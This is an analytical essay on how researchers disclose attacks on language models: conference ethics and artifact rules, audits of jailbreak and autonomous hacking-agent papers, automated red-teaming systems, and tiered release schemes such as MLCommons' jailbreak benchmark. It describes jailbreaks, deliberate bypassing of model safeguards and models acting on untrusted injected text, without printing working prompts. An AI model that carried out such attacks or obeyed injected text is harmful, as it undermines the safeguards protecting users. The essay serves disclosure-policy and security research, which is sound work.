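Under the same guidelines, USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability to the responsible party as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons for another timetable. In 2026, it could reject a paper if its authors had neither reported the vulnerability before submission nor argued convincingly for waiting. The main text of the 2027 call has no separate notification rule, so authors will find one only if they follow the recommendation to read the older guidelines. Those guidelines also include a reminder that the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish at all.

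IEEE S&P has also loosened its procedure, though less. *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* required a separate ethics section in every submitted paper, even if the section contained only the word "None". For 2027, authors fill in a field on the submission form and add the section to the paper only after acceptance.

### Rules at other conferences

ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 resembles the USENIX rules but is less strict after acceptance. Each paper needs an Open Science appendix that lists all the artifacts needed to evaluate its main contributions, and authors must explicitly justify any they cannot share. Acceptable reasons include responsible disclosure and the risks of releasing attack methods "prematurely". Reviewers may reject a paper if a central claim depends on a missing artifact and the justification is unconvincing. After acceptance, ACM CCS only encourages authors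 to move their artifacts to a permanent public repository.

ACM CCS also encourages authors who cannot share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts that still let reviewers assess the method. The teapot team could supply its program with the most effective sentences blacked out or replaced with harmless ones. USENIX prefers to receive the complete files and trust the reviewers with them. The redacted version is safer if a reviewer is careless or someone breaks into the submission system, but it is weaker evidence because reviewers cannot confirm that the missing sentences work. Under ACM CCS's confidentiality rule, a reviewer who shares artifacts or downloads them for other purposes can lose the position and be banned from future reviewing and submission.

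The Open Science appendix has spread beyond the four leading conferences. The AsiaCCS 2027 *Call for Papers* requires one, although it can be just an anonymous link. Authors with valid reasons for not providing artifacts have to say so there.

IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to provide artifacts but does not require them. Authors must notify affected parties of a vulnerability in a deployed system by the deadline for replying to reviews, and only the chairs can allow a longer wait, in exceptional cases. Reviewers may treat a failure to notify as grounds for rejection. Authors who develop new attacks must also discuss in detail how people could use them for harm.

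NDSS gives authors the most freedom of the four. The ethics section is optional. Once a paper is accepted, the conference strongly encourages its authors to release their artifacts, which they can submit for its artifact evaluation. Authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability should describe how they disclosed it, or at least discuss their plan for disclosing it. The program committee can reject a paper that does not deal adequately with ethical or legal concerns.

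The machine-learning and language-processing venues were not designed around attacks, and their requirements reflect this. NeurIPS (2026) requires enough information to reproduce a paper's results, but a description of the code can be enough. It encourages authors to upload code for reviewers and asks for an explanation if the code is not self-contained and executable. The possible reasons it lists are practical, such as a need for special hardware or commercial software, and do not include danger. NeurIPS is stricter about timing in its evaluations and datasets track, where it expects datasets and code by the full-paper deadline. In its code of ethics, it also asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct.

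NeurIPS tells authors who find security flaws to follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This lets the affected company decide the timing, whereas IEEE S&P sets its own deadline. The NeurIPS rule works well if the company has a sensible procedure, but authors get no further guidance if the company has none or ignores reports. NeurIPS can impose severe penalties for breaking its code, including revoking a paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions.

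ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions on language processing, relies on a checklist. One question is whether authors discussed the risks of their work, with adversarial attacks given as an example. Suggested ways to reduce risk include gated release of models and publishing defences along with attacks. No question covers whether authors told the affected developer. Authors can answer "No" to any question if they give a reason, and that answer is not grounds for rejection. Only those who systematically fail to answer face rejection without review.

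| Venue | What authors must release | What excuses withholding | Must they notify developers? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Every submitted artifact that can be public | Licensing, adversarial risk, harm to study subjects, among others | Expected under the 2026 guidelines, which remain recommended reading | Loss of the conditional acceptance |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Artifacts for reviewers where possible; a permanent public copy is encouraged | Licensing, responsible disclosure, safety or privacy of study subjects, premature release of attack methods | Responsible disclosure is one of the steps to discuss in the ethics section | Possible rejection if reviewers cannot check a central claim |
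| IEEE S&P 2027 | Nothing, but artifacts are strongly encouraged | No excuse needed | Yes, by the deadline for replying to reviews | Possible rejection for failing to notify |
| NDSS 2027 | Nothing, but artifacts are strongly encouraged | No excuse needed | Authors should report or plan disclosure of high-impact flaws | Possible rejection over unresolved ethical or legal concerns |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Enough information to reproduce the results | Practical obstacles to running the code | Authors should follow the system owner's procedure | Rejection, loss of publication status or other sanctions for ethics violations |
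| ACL Rolling Review | Nothing, but authors must answer a checklist | Any proper justification | Not on the checklist | Rejection without review for systematically failing to answer |

Openness is the default at all six venues, but only the first two make authors defend a decision to withhold. A team that wants to publish its mechanism but withhold its prompts can do so at any of them. IEEE S&P and NDSS let it leave the prompts out if the reviewers still find the results convincing, while USENIX Security requires it to claim an exception and, in most cases, show the reviewers the withheld material. The USENIX approach gives better evidence that the withheld material is real, so stricter openness rules may suit tiered disclosure better than lax ones.

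The venues also influence how dangerous the published attacks are. For papers on machine learning security, ACM CCS normally requires a threat model that identifies the attacker and the parts of the system under attack, and shows how general and practical the attack is. It treats collections of examples and trial-and-error probes as out of scope. USENIX asked for a similar threat model in 2026. A paper reporting a single prompt that makes one chatbot rude would have little chance at either conference. A paper is stronger if its attack works across several model families, but a jailbreak also ranks as more severe on Anthropic's scale if it works broadly and is easy to use. A finding published in an ordinary academic paper is therefore not necessarily lower-risk.

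### How consistently the ethics rules are applied

The best evidence on how conferences handle ethics comes from *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, which Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues presented at ACM CCS in November 2026. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences, along with 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Most of the senior researchers had chaired a program or ethics committee.

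The rules are fairly new. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, followed by NDSS in 2015 and IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees linked these committees partly to a 2021 scandal, when IEEE S&P accepted a paper whose authors had secretly submitted vulnerable code to the Linux operating system to see if its maintainers would notice. NDSS now also has a committee, while ACM CCS leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

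A research ethics committee sees only the fraction of papers that ordinary reviewers flag for ethical concerns. One or two committee members read each flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation. The program chairs make the decision, and the committee has no formal power to reject a paper.

The weak point of ethics review is its reliance on reviewers to flag papers. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees worried that reviewers who concentrate on technical questions overlook ethical ones, and one suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. The worry seems particularly relevant to attack papers, because a reviewer who has read dozens of jailbreak papers may no longer find a page of working prompts unusual. The relaxed 2027 rule at USENIX Security could make this worse, since a paper with no ethics appendix gives the reviewer one less reminder to consider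 ethics.

Decisions also vary between conferences. One interviewee had seen a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. This is one person's recollection, and the two versions may have differed, but the rules make such a result plausible. Half of the interviewees noted that the guidelines change from year to year even at the same conference. A senior researcher complained that every program chair wants to run experiments and that the community does not evaluate those experiments.

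The mandatory ethics section, one of those experiments, caught many authors unprepared. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first round for USENIX Security 2025, primarily because of missing ethics sections. More than half of the interviewees found that writing such sections helped them reflect on their research. Others put in as little effort as possible, and two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section mandatory with clearly defined exceptions, but USENIX has done the opposite.

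Interviewees agreed more about notification. They considered coordinated disclosure crucial and thought it was the area where the community has the most experience and could have the most rules. They still wanted to allow exceptions, for instance when a vendor had broken an embargo before or makes hardware that takes years to redesign. Unlike mistreatment of study participants, which cannot be undone, a missing notification is one of the easier problems to fix, since authors can often deal with it while they reply to the reviews.

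These findings are weak evidence of how often conferences make mistakes. Twenty interviews cannot show how common an opinion is, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part. Only five interviewees listed machine learning among their research areas. The study covered research ethics in general and did not test whether reviewers agree about what counts as adversarial risk. It therefore cannot establish whether USENIX Security accepts too many or too few excuses for withholding attack code.

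Interviewees strongly supported adding outside ethics experts to the committees, which USENIX Security had already tried in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical members. They also liked the idea of one committee for all four conferences, but doubted that anyone could organise it. Hantke and colleagues propose a shared steering body that would write common policies and advise researchers while they are still designing a study. Researchers planning an attack paper could then settle what to release before they post a preprint.

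A committee that acts later has few good options. Interviewees mostly favoured rejecting work that relied on unethical methods, however impressive the results, although one junior researcher objected that publication lets more people look for a mitigation. Conferences have occasionally compromised by accepting a controversial paper and printing a statement about the ethical concerns on its first page. One senior interviewee pointed out that many readers never see it because they download the preprint.

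## What authors of attack papers actually release and report

Two research teams each read several dozen attack papers and tallied what authors reported doing. In both sets, authors hardly ever mention telling a developer about an attack, and many share no code.

### Language-security papers, 2019 to 2024

Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They searched it for "security" together with terms for common attacks, such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and kept those clearly about security. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. They estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of the security papers at the field's main venues.

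For each paper, they recorded whether the authors discussed ethics, mentioned misuse, reported coordinated disclosure and shared their code. To find reports of coordinated disclosure, they read the footnotes and the sections where authors would normally mention it, then searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure.

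In 41 papers (51%), the authors did not discuss ethics. Only 37% of the papers mentioned misuse, most often in work on backdoors and least often in work on adversarial examples. Some authors claimed that their research carried no risk, usually because they were proposing a defence. At least one team, however, warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

Lent and colleagues also found that 36% of the papers were functionally closed-source, with a dead link, an empty page or no repository at all. They treat this as a failure of openness because busy defenders then have to rebuild the attack themselves. They did not record why the code was missing. Some teams may have withheld it as a precaution, but others may just never have uploaded it, so the 36% does not measure tiered disclosure.

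The lack of coordinated disclosure is partly excusable. Many teams attacked small models they had trained themselves, so they had no outside developer to warn. Many others used BERT and RoBERTa, older language models well behind the state of the art. The sample also includes papers that only propose defences, which may have no new weakness to report.

The excuse does not apply to every paper. Google and Meta still distribute official versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which remain widely used. Some teams studied newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, and did not mention disclosure either. Disclosure was possible. Lent and colleagues point to a 2024 paper outside their sample, by Nicholas Carlini and others, in which the team says it reported its attack to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

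### Papers on autonomous hacking agents

The second audit covers more dangerous research, on autonomous hacking agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in. Security professionals can use these agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weak points. But anyone who obtains an agent can also use it against a stranger's network, so these papers are a poor guide to lower-risk findings. They are still useful here because the researchers face the same choice about releasing code and prompts, and because some of them bypassed the safeguards of the model inside the agent, which is itself an AI security finding.

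*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audits 54 papers that introduce these agents. In June 2026, Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers by searching the Scopus database and another 19 by following citations to two early papers. Happe coded all 54 on eleven points and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. Five of the 54 papers are their own, including one of the two early ones.

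In 31 papers (57%), the researchers recognised dual use, the possibility that the agent could serve criminals as well as defenders. Only eight papers (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted three measures as concrete: reporting a new vulnerability or safeguard bypass to the company concerned, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. The share rises to 33% if generic advice, such as a recommendation to harden systems, also counts. By contrast, 91% of the papers described precautions to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment.

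The papers divide into four groups by what they released:

| Release | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts in the paper, but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Code withheld or access restricted, for stated security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| No statement about availability | 23 | 43% |

Half of the papers released code or offensive prompts. Very few described a deliberate restriction, and the largest group mentioned neither release nor restriction. Recognising the danger was not associated with withholding material, as dual use was mentioned in 70% of the papers that released something and 44% of the others.

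Papers that released code or prompts were also more likely to include some countermeasure. Counting generic advice, 11 of 27 did (41%), compared with 7 of the 27 that released nothing (26%). Happe and Cito do not report a statistical test of this difference, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.39, so the gap could easily be chance. Withholding for security reasons itself counts as a countermeasure, so the 7 include four papers that qualify whether or not they gave any advice. The other 23 papers that released nothing never explained why. The result is no evidence that openness makes authors more helpful to defenders, though it does count against the assumption that authors who release nothing are the careful ones.

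Happe and Cito report a test of whether papers that recognised dual use were more likely to offer defensive measures. Of the papers that recognised it, 52% offered at least generic measures, compared with 9% of those that did not (p = 0.001). For concrete measures, the figures were 23% and 4%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Nine papers (17%) described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported the bypass to the model's provider. The only team in the sample to find new vulnerabilities in conventional products did tell the vendors, and three other teams contacted model providers about dangerous capabilities they had observed. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers don't think to report a safeguard bypass because they see it as a by-product of getting the agent to work. That seems plausible, since bypassing safeguards goes back to the two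 early papers, and later researchers may have copied it as an ordinary step in building an agent.

### Limits of the two audits

Both audits measure what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team could have emailed OpenAI without mentioning it in the paper, particularly if the conference never asked. So Happe and Cito describe a missing item as a gap in reporting and don't accuse anyone of misconduct.

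Their main result also depends on how one counts the 23 papers without a statement. If code was withheld as a precaution in all 23 cases, and generic advice counted too, the share with some countermeasure would rise from 15% to 70%. That is implausibly generous, but the true share could be well above 15%.

The samples are small, especially for the most striking results. None of nine teams reported a safeguard bypass, but the true rate could still be more than one in four. The 80 language-security papers are firmer evidence that authors rarely declare coordinated disclosure, although the search terms focused on older kinds of attack and may have missed much of the work on jailbreaks. Lent and colleagues also excluded preprints, where many jailbreak papers first appear.

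Happe and Cito, who included preprints, found little sign that practice was worse outside peer-reviewed venues. Preprints discussed ethical questions about one and a half times as often as peer-reviewed papers, and all four restricted releases came from preprints. Preprints also released code or prompts more often (68% versus 40%). None of these differences was statistically significant, but peer review had no obvious benefit.

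The two sets of results cannot be combined into a trend because they cover different subfields. Most of the language-security papers came with code, while most of the hacking-agent papers did not, which could reflect greater caution about hacking tools or different habits. Most of the papers in both audits also predate the 2026 conference rules. Only 37% of the agent papers had a separate ethics section. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P both required one for 2026, so authors may now report more than these papers did.

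### What recent papers release and withhold

Some recent papers explain their decisions at length. Three of them describe automated systems for testing language models with jailbreaks. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was posted in March 2025 and later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) is a small study by an independent researcher. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports tests on 36 models from 11 families.

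| | Zhou and colleagues | Owiredu-Ashley | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | Example attack code and the system's own prompts, in appendices | Evaluation code, conversation logs, scores and the reasoning behind them | Code, strategy library, seed prompts and results of some experiments |
| Withheld material | None specified in the disclosure statement | Successful attack prompts and descriptions of two test objectives | The full collection of attacks found during testing |
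| Access to withheld material | Not applicable | On request to the author | On request, for developers of the tested models |
| Notice to developers | All relevant providers, before publication | None | None before submission |
| Main reason | Reducing misuse while advancing security research | The weaknesses were already well known | The test requests and attack strategies were already public |

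These papers most often compromise by publishing the code and withholding the prompts that worked. Owiredu-Ashley argues that exact templates could help attackers carry out attacks without a matching benefit to research. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) also restricts the full set of successful prompts and the system's memory of past attacks, and releases the remaining code and data "in a controlled manner". *AutoRed* (2025) describes its dataset of generated prompts as open-source but shares it only with people who apply for it.

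Releasing code but withholding prompts is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because a tool that generates attacks stays useful after a developer has blocked any particular prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed withhold their collection of attacks, but they point out that anyone testing a model can use the released program to generate a new collection. Owiredu-Ashley withholds a handful of prompts but lists the model that wrote them among the materials for release.

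Withholding the prompts still does some good. A person who wants to misuse a chatbot can paste in a ready-made prompt within seconds, but running one of these systems takes equipment, some technical skill and access to the target model. Releasing the program also lets companies test their own products. The compromise makes sense if the main worry is casual copying, but it offers much less protection against anyone able to run the code.

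Alotaibi and Ahmed also limit what they print. Most of their examples show the structure of an attack with a placeholder where the harmful request would go. They include one complete prompt, with a shortened reply, to show that the model had produced harmful material.

At the other extreme, a 2026 paper by the security firm Dreadnode on testing Meta's Llama Scout included dangerous outputs word for word, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its authors, confirmed that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication and said the work was mainly for "awareness and research demonstration". He had not checked whether later versions of the model fixed the problems. He argued that the techniques were already public. That is a reasonable defence of describing them, but it does little to justify printing the outputs,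 which can be harmful even if the technique is not new.

### What recent papers say about notifying developers

Owiredu-Ashley told no developer because the study found "no novel technical vulnerability". The successful approaches were of types that other researchers had already described, and they did not depend on any one company's model. *OTTER* (2026) similarly describes its finding as a general weakness in the design of safeguards, with no specific bug to repair, and cites this as a reason to publish it. The researchers still notified OpenAI through its official security channel before submitting the paper.

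The *OTTER* approach seems better. A company may know about a type of attack but not that its newest model is vulnerable to it. The exact prompts would let the company check, and could help it block similar prompts. Owiredu-Ashley's prompts were apparently useful enough to attackers to be worth withholding, which suggests that the developers could have used them too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed are unusually frank about having given no notice. They offer three reasons: all the harmful requests came from public benchmarks that the companies already use, the attack strategies came from published research, and they were not releasing the full collection of attacks.

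The first reason is weak because a benchmark lists what a model should refuse to do, and a company can know the whole list without knowing which prompts defeat its safeguards. The second is stronger, but Alotaibi and Ahmed also report that their system often found combinations that were not in its original library. They say they intend to notify developers about "previously unreported attack structures" in future, and some of these combinations might well qualify. The third reason lowers the risk to the public but does not help companies fix their models. Alotaibi and Ahmed do promise to give any affected developer the relevant attacks on request, along with the model versions, test dates and settings, but a developer would have to notice the paper to make that request.

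Notifying the developers of all 36 models would also have taken some work. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't give this as a reason, but Lent and colleagues observe that language researchers gain credit for testing many models, while disclosure requires personal contact with each company.

Some researchers may also doubt that notifying developers achieves anything. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the field, found that developers' public responses to jailbreak papers were muted and mixed, and that most of the reported weaknesses persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT in response to a finding, but only after the researchers published it, 90 days after first notifying the company.

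Zhou and colleagues say they reported all the vulnerabilities they discovered to the relevant providers before publication. Their disclosure statement does not include company names, dates or replies, so readers cannot tell how long the developers had to respond or whether anyone fixed anything. The appendices contain operational detail, including the code of an example attack. Two of the four models in the main comparison were open-weight, so no fix could have reached every copy of those two.

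*RedAgent* (2024) says the researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Meta and would publish the code only after the known threats were mitigated. None of the three later papers in the table makes a similar promise, but one older paper is too little evidence to claim that practice has become laxer. Such a promise also has a drawback, since the code might never be released if the threats are never fixed.

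### The working norm

In their written rules, security conferences expect authors to share artifacts by default and usually ask them to notify affected developers. Stricter venues also require a reason for withholding artifacts. In practice, authors publish the result and the method, and decide for themselves whether to release the code. If they withhold anything for security reasons, it is usually the successful prompts. They notify the developer if they consider the weakness new or serious enough, but they seldom see jailbreaks that way.

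The evidence is strongest on whether researchers notify developers. Both audits found the same pattern, and two of the three detailed statements from 2025 and 2026 say that the researchers told no developer before publication. There is less evidence on withholding prompts. Only four of the 54 hacking-agent papers described a deliberate restriction, and the recent examples come from papers that discuss disclosure, so they don't represent papers that leave it out.

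The working norm does no harm for many lower-risk findings. For example, a team that fools its own classroom model has nobody to warn and can post everything. The problem is that authors appear to follow much the same norm when the stakes are higher, as with agents that can break into real networks. The usual compromise is also only a partial version of tiered disclosure. Under tiered disclosure, the developer would normally be among the first to receive the operational detail, but a team that withholds its prompts and notifies nobody leaves the developer with the same information as any other reader.

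Stricter reporting rules might not change this. Happe and Cito predict that authors will satisfy most of the 2026 requirements by describing possible harms, without doing more to prevent them. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and help for defenders instead, and researchers to report safeguard bypasses to model providers as they do other vulnerabilities. Alotaibi and Ahmed's statement is more candid than most, and a reader can examine each of its reasons, but the developers of the 36 models still had no warning.

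## How tiered disclosure divides a finding among audiences

Authors who release their code but keep back the prompts that worked have split a finding in two, and most of them stop there. They seldom explain who may see the restricted half, on what terms, or for how long. A complete tiered scheme settles all of this in advance. It has five parts:

- an assignment rule, which sorts the layers of the finding into tiers, each with its own audience;
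- a gatekeeper, who decides which people belong to the narrower audiences;
- conditions of access, which bind the people the gatekeeper admits;
- a record that lets outsiders check later what the restricted material contained;
- a release rule, which moves material to a wider audience after a date or an event.

The team that made shopping assistants recommend a teapot could easily set up such a scheme. It would publish the mechanism and the success rates, and deposit the sentences and the program that writes them with its university library. A librarian would give access to researchers who provide their names and sign a promise not to share the files. The paper would include a digital fingerprint of the files, and the library would open them to everyone after a year unless a shop gave a good reason to wait. The librarian would have to keep answering requests long after the team had moved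 to other work, and real schemes tend to be vague about who will do this.

### What MLCommons published and withheld

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, is a useful case because it contains no new attacks. Maple and colleagues applied twelve known techniques, taken from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, to 264 harmful requests. They chose the requests, 24 for each of the eleven hazards, from a public practice set of about 12,000. The team treated the combination as sensitive even though the techniques and requests already existed outside MLCommons.

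| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A taxonomy of 17 mechanisms in eight categories | The particular attacks chosen, with their code and settings |
| Prompts | The method for choosing and screening requests | The finished attack prompts, and which attack went with which request |
| Scoring | The rubric, the rules for calling a response unsafe, the stages of the automated evaluator and its error rates | The models that act as judges, their instructions, and the thresholds and rules for combining their verdicts |
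| Results | An overall grade for each named model; results by hazard and by attack category, pooled across models | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Raw evidence | None | Responses, human annotations and scoring records |

A reader can learn, for example, that role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, but not which role-play the team used. The figure gives an attacker a very broad hint about where to start.

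Maple and colleagues withheld the attacks and prompts for two reasons, one of which was the risk of misuse. Before the main experiment, they tried each attack in a range of configurations on about fifteen trial requests and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. They could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. An attacker starting from the published literature would have to do the same testing, so a list of the attacks and settings that still work would save real effort even if every item on it were already public.

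The other reason was to prevent cheating. A developer who knows the test prompts can train a model to refuse those prompts and nothing else, and one who knows the judges can tune a model to score well with them. This concern has little to do with danger and would apply equally to a benchmark on a harmless subject. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to release them openly. That makes results easier to reproduce, but it also lets developers raise their scores without making their models more robust.

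The concern about cheating also changes who gets the most detail. In coordinated disclosure, the developer normally gets the operational detail first. Maple and colleagues think developers should receive a description of the general failure and the safety property it affects, while the test prompts stay protected. An auditor may therefore see more than the company whose model failed. This makes sense for prompts that MLCommons wants to reuse, but it would be a poor rule for a single finding, because the developer may need the exact prompts to build and test a fix.

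MLCommons withheld the detailed results mainly because they were unreliable. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B gave unsafe answers 3.3 percentage points more often under attack, and that the unsafe share for violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67% across all eight models. It did not report how GPT-OSS 120B handled violent crime. Each model answered only 24 plain requests per hazard, so a single response changes its rate by about four percentage points. Even the pooled figure of 1.56% represents just three unsafe responses out of 192.

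The automated evaluator creates a larger problem. It labeled 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe, and it returns only a yes or no, without a measure of confidence. Any margin of error would have covered sampling error but not the evaluator's mistakes. MLCommons had agreed not to publish such sensitive results without proper margins of error, so it withheld them for every hazard, including defamation and intellectual property, where a ranking of models would hardly help anyone do serious harm.

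The restricted tier therefore holds prompts that might help attackers, test material that developers might exploit, and figures that might be wrong. Each should have its own release rule. MLCommons has one for the figures, most of which it plans to publish once it can attach margins of error. For the prompts and code, Maple and colleagues promise only to revisit their approach for version 1.1. They could reasonably release the test material when they retire it from the benchmark. It is harder to decide when to release prompts that work, because all eight models are open-weight.

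The process for granting access to the full evidence is the least developed part of the scheme. MLCommons keeps that evidence for "authorized auditors and researchers under controlled conditions", and reports one review so far, in which a member organisation examined the attack implementations. This is better than no review, but a consortium member is not fully independent, and working attack code doesn't establish that the scoring was right. In their discussion of disclosure, Maple and colleagues do not explain how a researcher becomes authorised, where to apply or what to sign.

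Such a sceptic might look for mistakes like one the team noticed after running the tests. One attack had used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight under test. This may have made the model look weaker than it was, although the team calculated that its grade would not change. Readers know about the overlap only because Maple and colleagues reported it, since the published material does not identify the attack.

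### Rules for sorting material

MLCommons sorted its material after assessing its own benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offer a general rule that any evaluator could apply. They cover tests of whether a model could help someone cause large-scale biological harm, so the stakes are far higher than in most jailbreak papers. The forum drew up three tiers from discussions among experts:

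| Tier | Audience | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general method, models tested, redacted example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, go-betweens | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for getting more out of a model |
| Private | Those who need the information to act, such as the developer or a national security body | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

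The forum shares information widely only when it is highly confident that doing so is safe, so disagreement among experts leads to secrecy. Many experts wanted evaluators to publish their techniques for improving a model's performance, but those techniques went into the middle tier because there was no consensus. USENIX Security instead puts the burden on authors who want to withhold something. The forum's default is easy to defend for biological threats, but applied to the teapot, it would restrict a great deal of harmless material whenever one cautious colleague objected.

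The tier can also depend on what the evaluation finds. The Frontier Model Forum marks eight of its eighteen categories of information in this way, including the names of the models. This leaves room for unexpected results, but the choice of tier can itself reveal the result. If a company usually names the models it tests and one report leaves the name out, an attentive reader will suspect that something went badly wrong. MLCommons avoids this problem by withholding the breakdown by hazard for every model, but this means it withholds harmless results too.

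The forum's advice on whether to name the affected model is also hard to follow in the case that matters most. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help reduce the risk, but elsewhere it advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply when a team finds such a flaw in a downloadable model.

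Tiers can also divide a single document. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 ways that systems built on language models come to act on text they should have treated as untrusted. Some of the tests led models to write something close to a harmful program. In the public version, Schwarz replaced system calls, file paths and credential locations with placeholders but left the order of the steps intact. Readers can still follow what happened, which would be impossible if the whole passage were removed. A capable programmer could fill in many of the blanks, so the redaction mainly prevents casual copying.

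Schwarz's restricted set contains the full transcripts and a list matching models to their providers. Restricting the list is puzzling because the public paper already names all four models.

Navaie proposes four disclosure levels for AI safety research, from L0 to L3. At L0, everything is public. At L1, authors publish the files but redact dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and record why. At L2, they share sensitive files with vetted outsiders who will repeat the work or try to break it. At L3, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen.

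The ladder's levels work better as options to combine than as successive steps, because L3 concerns when a finding is released and the others concern who sees it. The teapot team could use three levels at once by redacting its paper, showing the redacted sentences to a vetted colleague and releasing them a year later.

Navaie wants to make the evidence for a claim visible without handing over the capability behind it. Navaie's model is the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect records but keep their manufacturing methods private. The comparison fits jailbreaks imperfectly, because nobody can properly check a jailbreak without seeing the prompts, whereas a doctor can judge a drug from the trial data without knowing how to make it.

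### Who admits the readers

The most developed example of a gatekeeper comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch customers who ask for hazardous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and others reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite dangerous ones, such as the poison ricin, so that the software did not recognise them. This was plainly a higher-risk finding, and the researchers delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted patches.

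The team also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. Microsoft, which led the project, describes the compromise in *When AI Meets Biology*. The team placed its data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and *Science* accepted the arrangement.

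An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms and is tailored to the material they will receive. The several tiers of material range from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the programme running indefinitely, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

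The same team used the arrangement again in July 2026. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening software could still catch the redesigned proteins when a customer ordered the DNA in short pieces. The public paper reports how well each tool did but identifies the four providers only by number. Researchers must request the supplementary data from IBBIS.

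Those data cover about 700,000 fragments from the proteins of concern and about 170,000 from a control group of harmless ones. Wittmann and colleagues describe all the supplementary data as a potential information hazard, but don't explain why the harmless part is restricted too. There may be a good reason, since a record of which harmless fragments set off an alarm could help someone work out how the software classifies fragments. The 2026 USENIX rules required authors to publish every harmless file, so under those rules Wittmann and colleagues would have had to make that argument.

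Even people who worked on the project haven't settled where to draw such lines. The National Academies quote James Diggans, a co-author of both papers, as wanting "more formal norms" for deciding what is a significant information hazard. He also asked for a shared vocabulary so that people would stop talking past each other.

IBBIS is not wholly independent of the researchers. It is listed among the authors' institutions on the 2026 paper, and Microsoft's endowment supports the programme. A rival who wanted to overturn the result would be applying to an organisation with ties to the people who produced it. Still, IBBIS has a committee, a procedure and continuing funding, which is far more than an author handling requests by email can offer.

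It is much harder to tell how well the programme works, because neither Microsoft nor Wittmann and colleagues report how many researchers have applied, how many the committee has approved, or how long they waited. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee admits every qualified applicant or never replies. Yearly figures on requests, approvals, refusals and waiting times would reveal nothing dangerous, and would let people judge whether the model should spread to other fields, as Microsoft hopes it will.

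The other schemes have less to offer an applicant:

| Scheme | Gatekeeper | Who may see restricted material | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | MLCommons | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | "Controlled conditions", with no details |
| Schwarz | The author | Reviewers and editors at publication venues; affected providers | Confidentiality, no redistribution |
| Navaie | A review committee sets the restrictions | Vetted replicators and red-teamers | Responsible-disclosure terms |
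| Frontier Model Forum | None named | Trusted networks, or only those who need to act | Not specified |
| Microsoft | IBBIS and its expert committee | Researchers with a legitimate, relevant purpose | A tailored agreement with non-disclosure terms |

Schwarz's scheme is clear about reviewers and companies but leaves out most scientists. For everyone else, access is "not automatically granted or advertised". A researcher at another university can email to ask for access but has no way of knowing what would count as a good reason.

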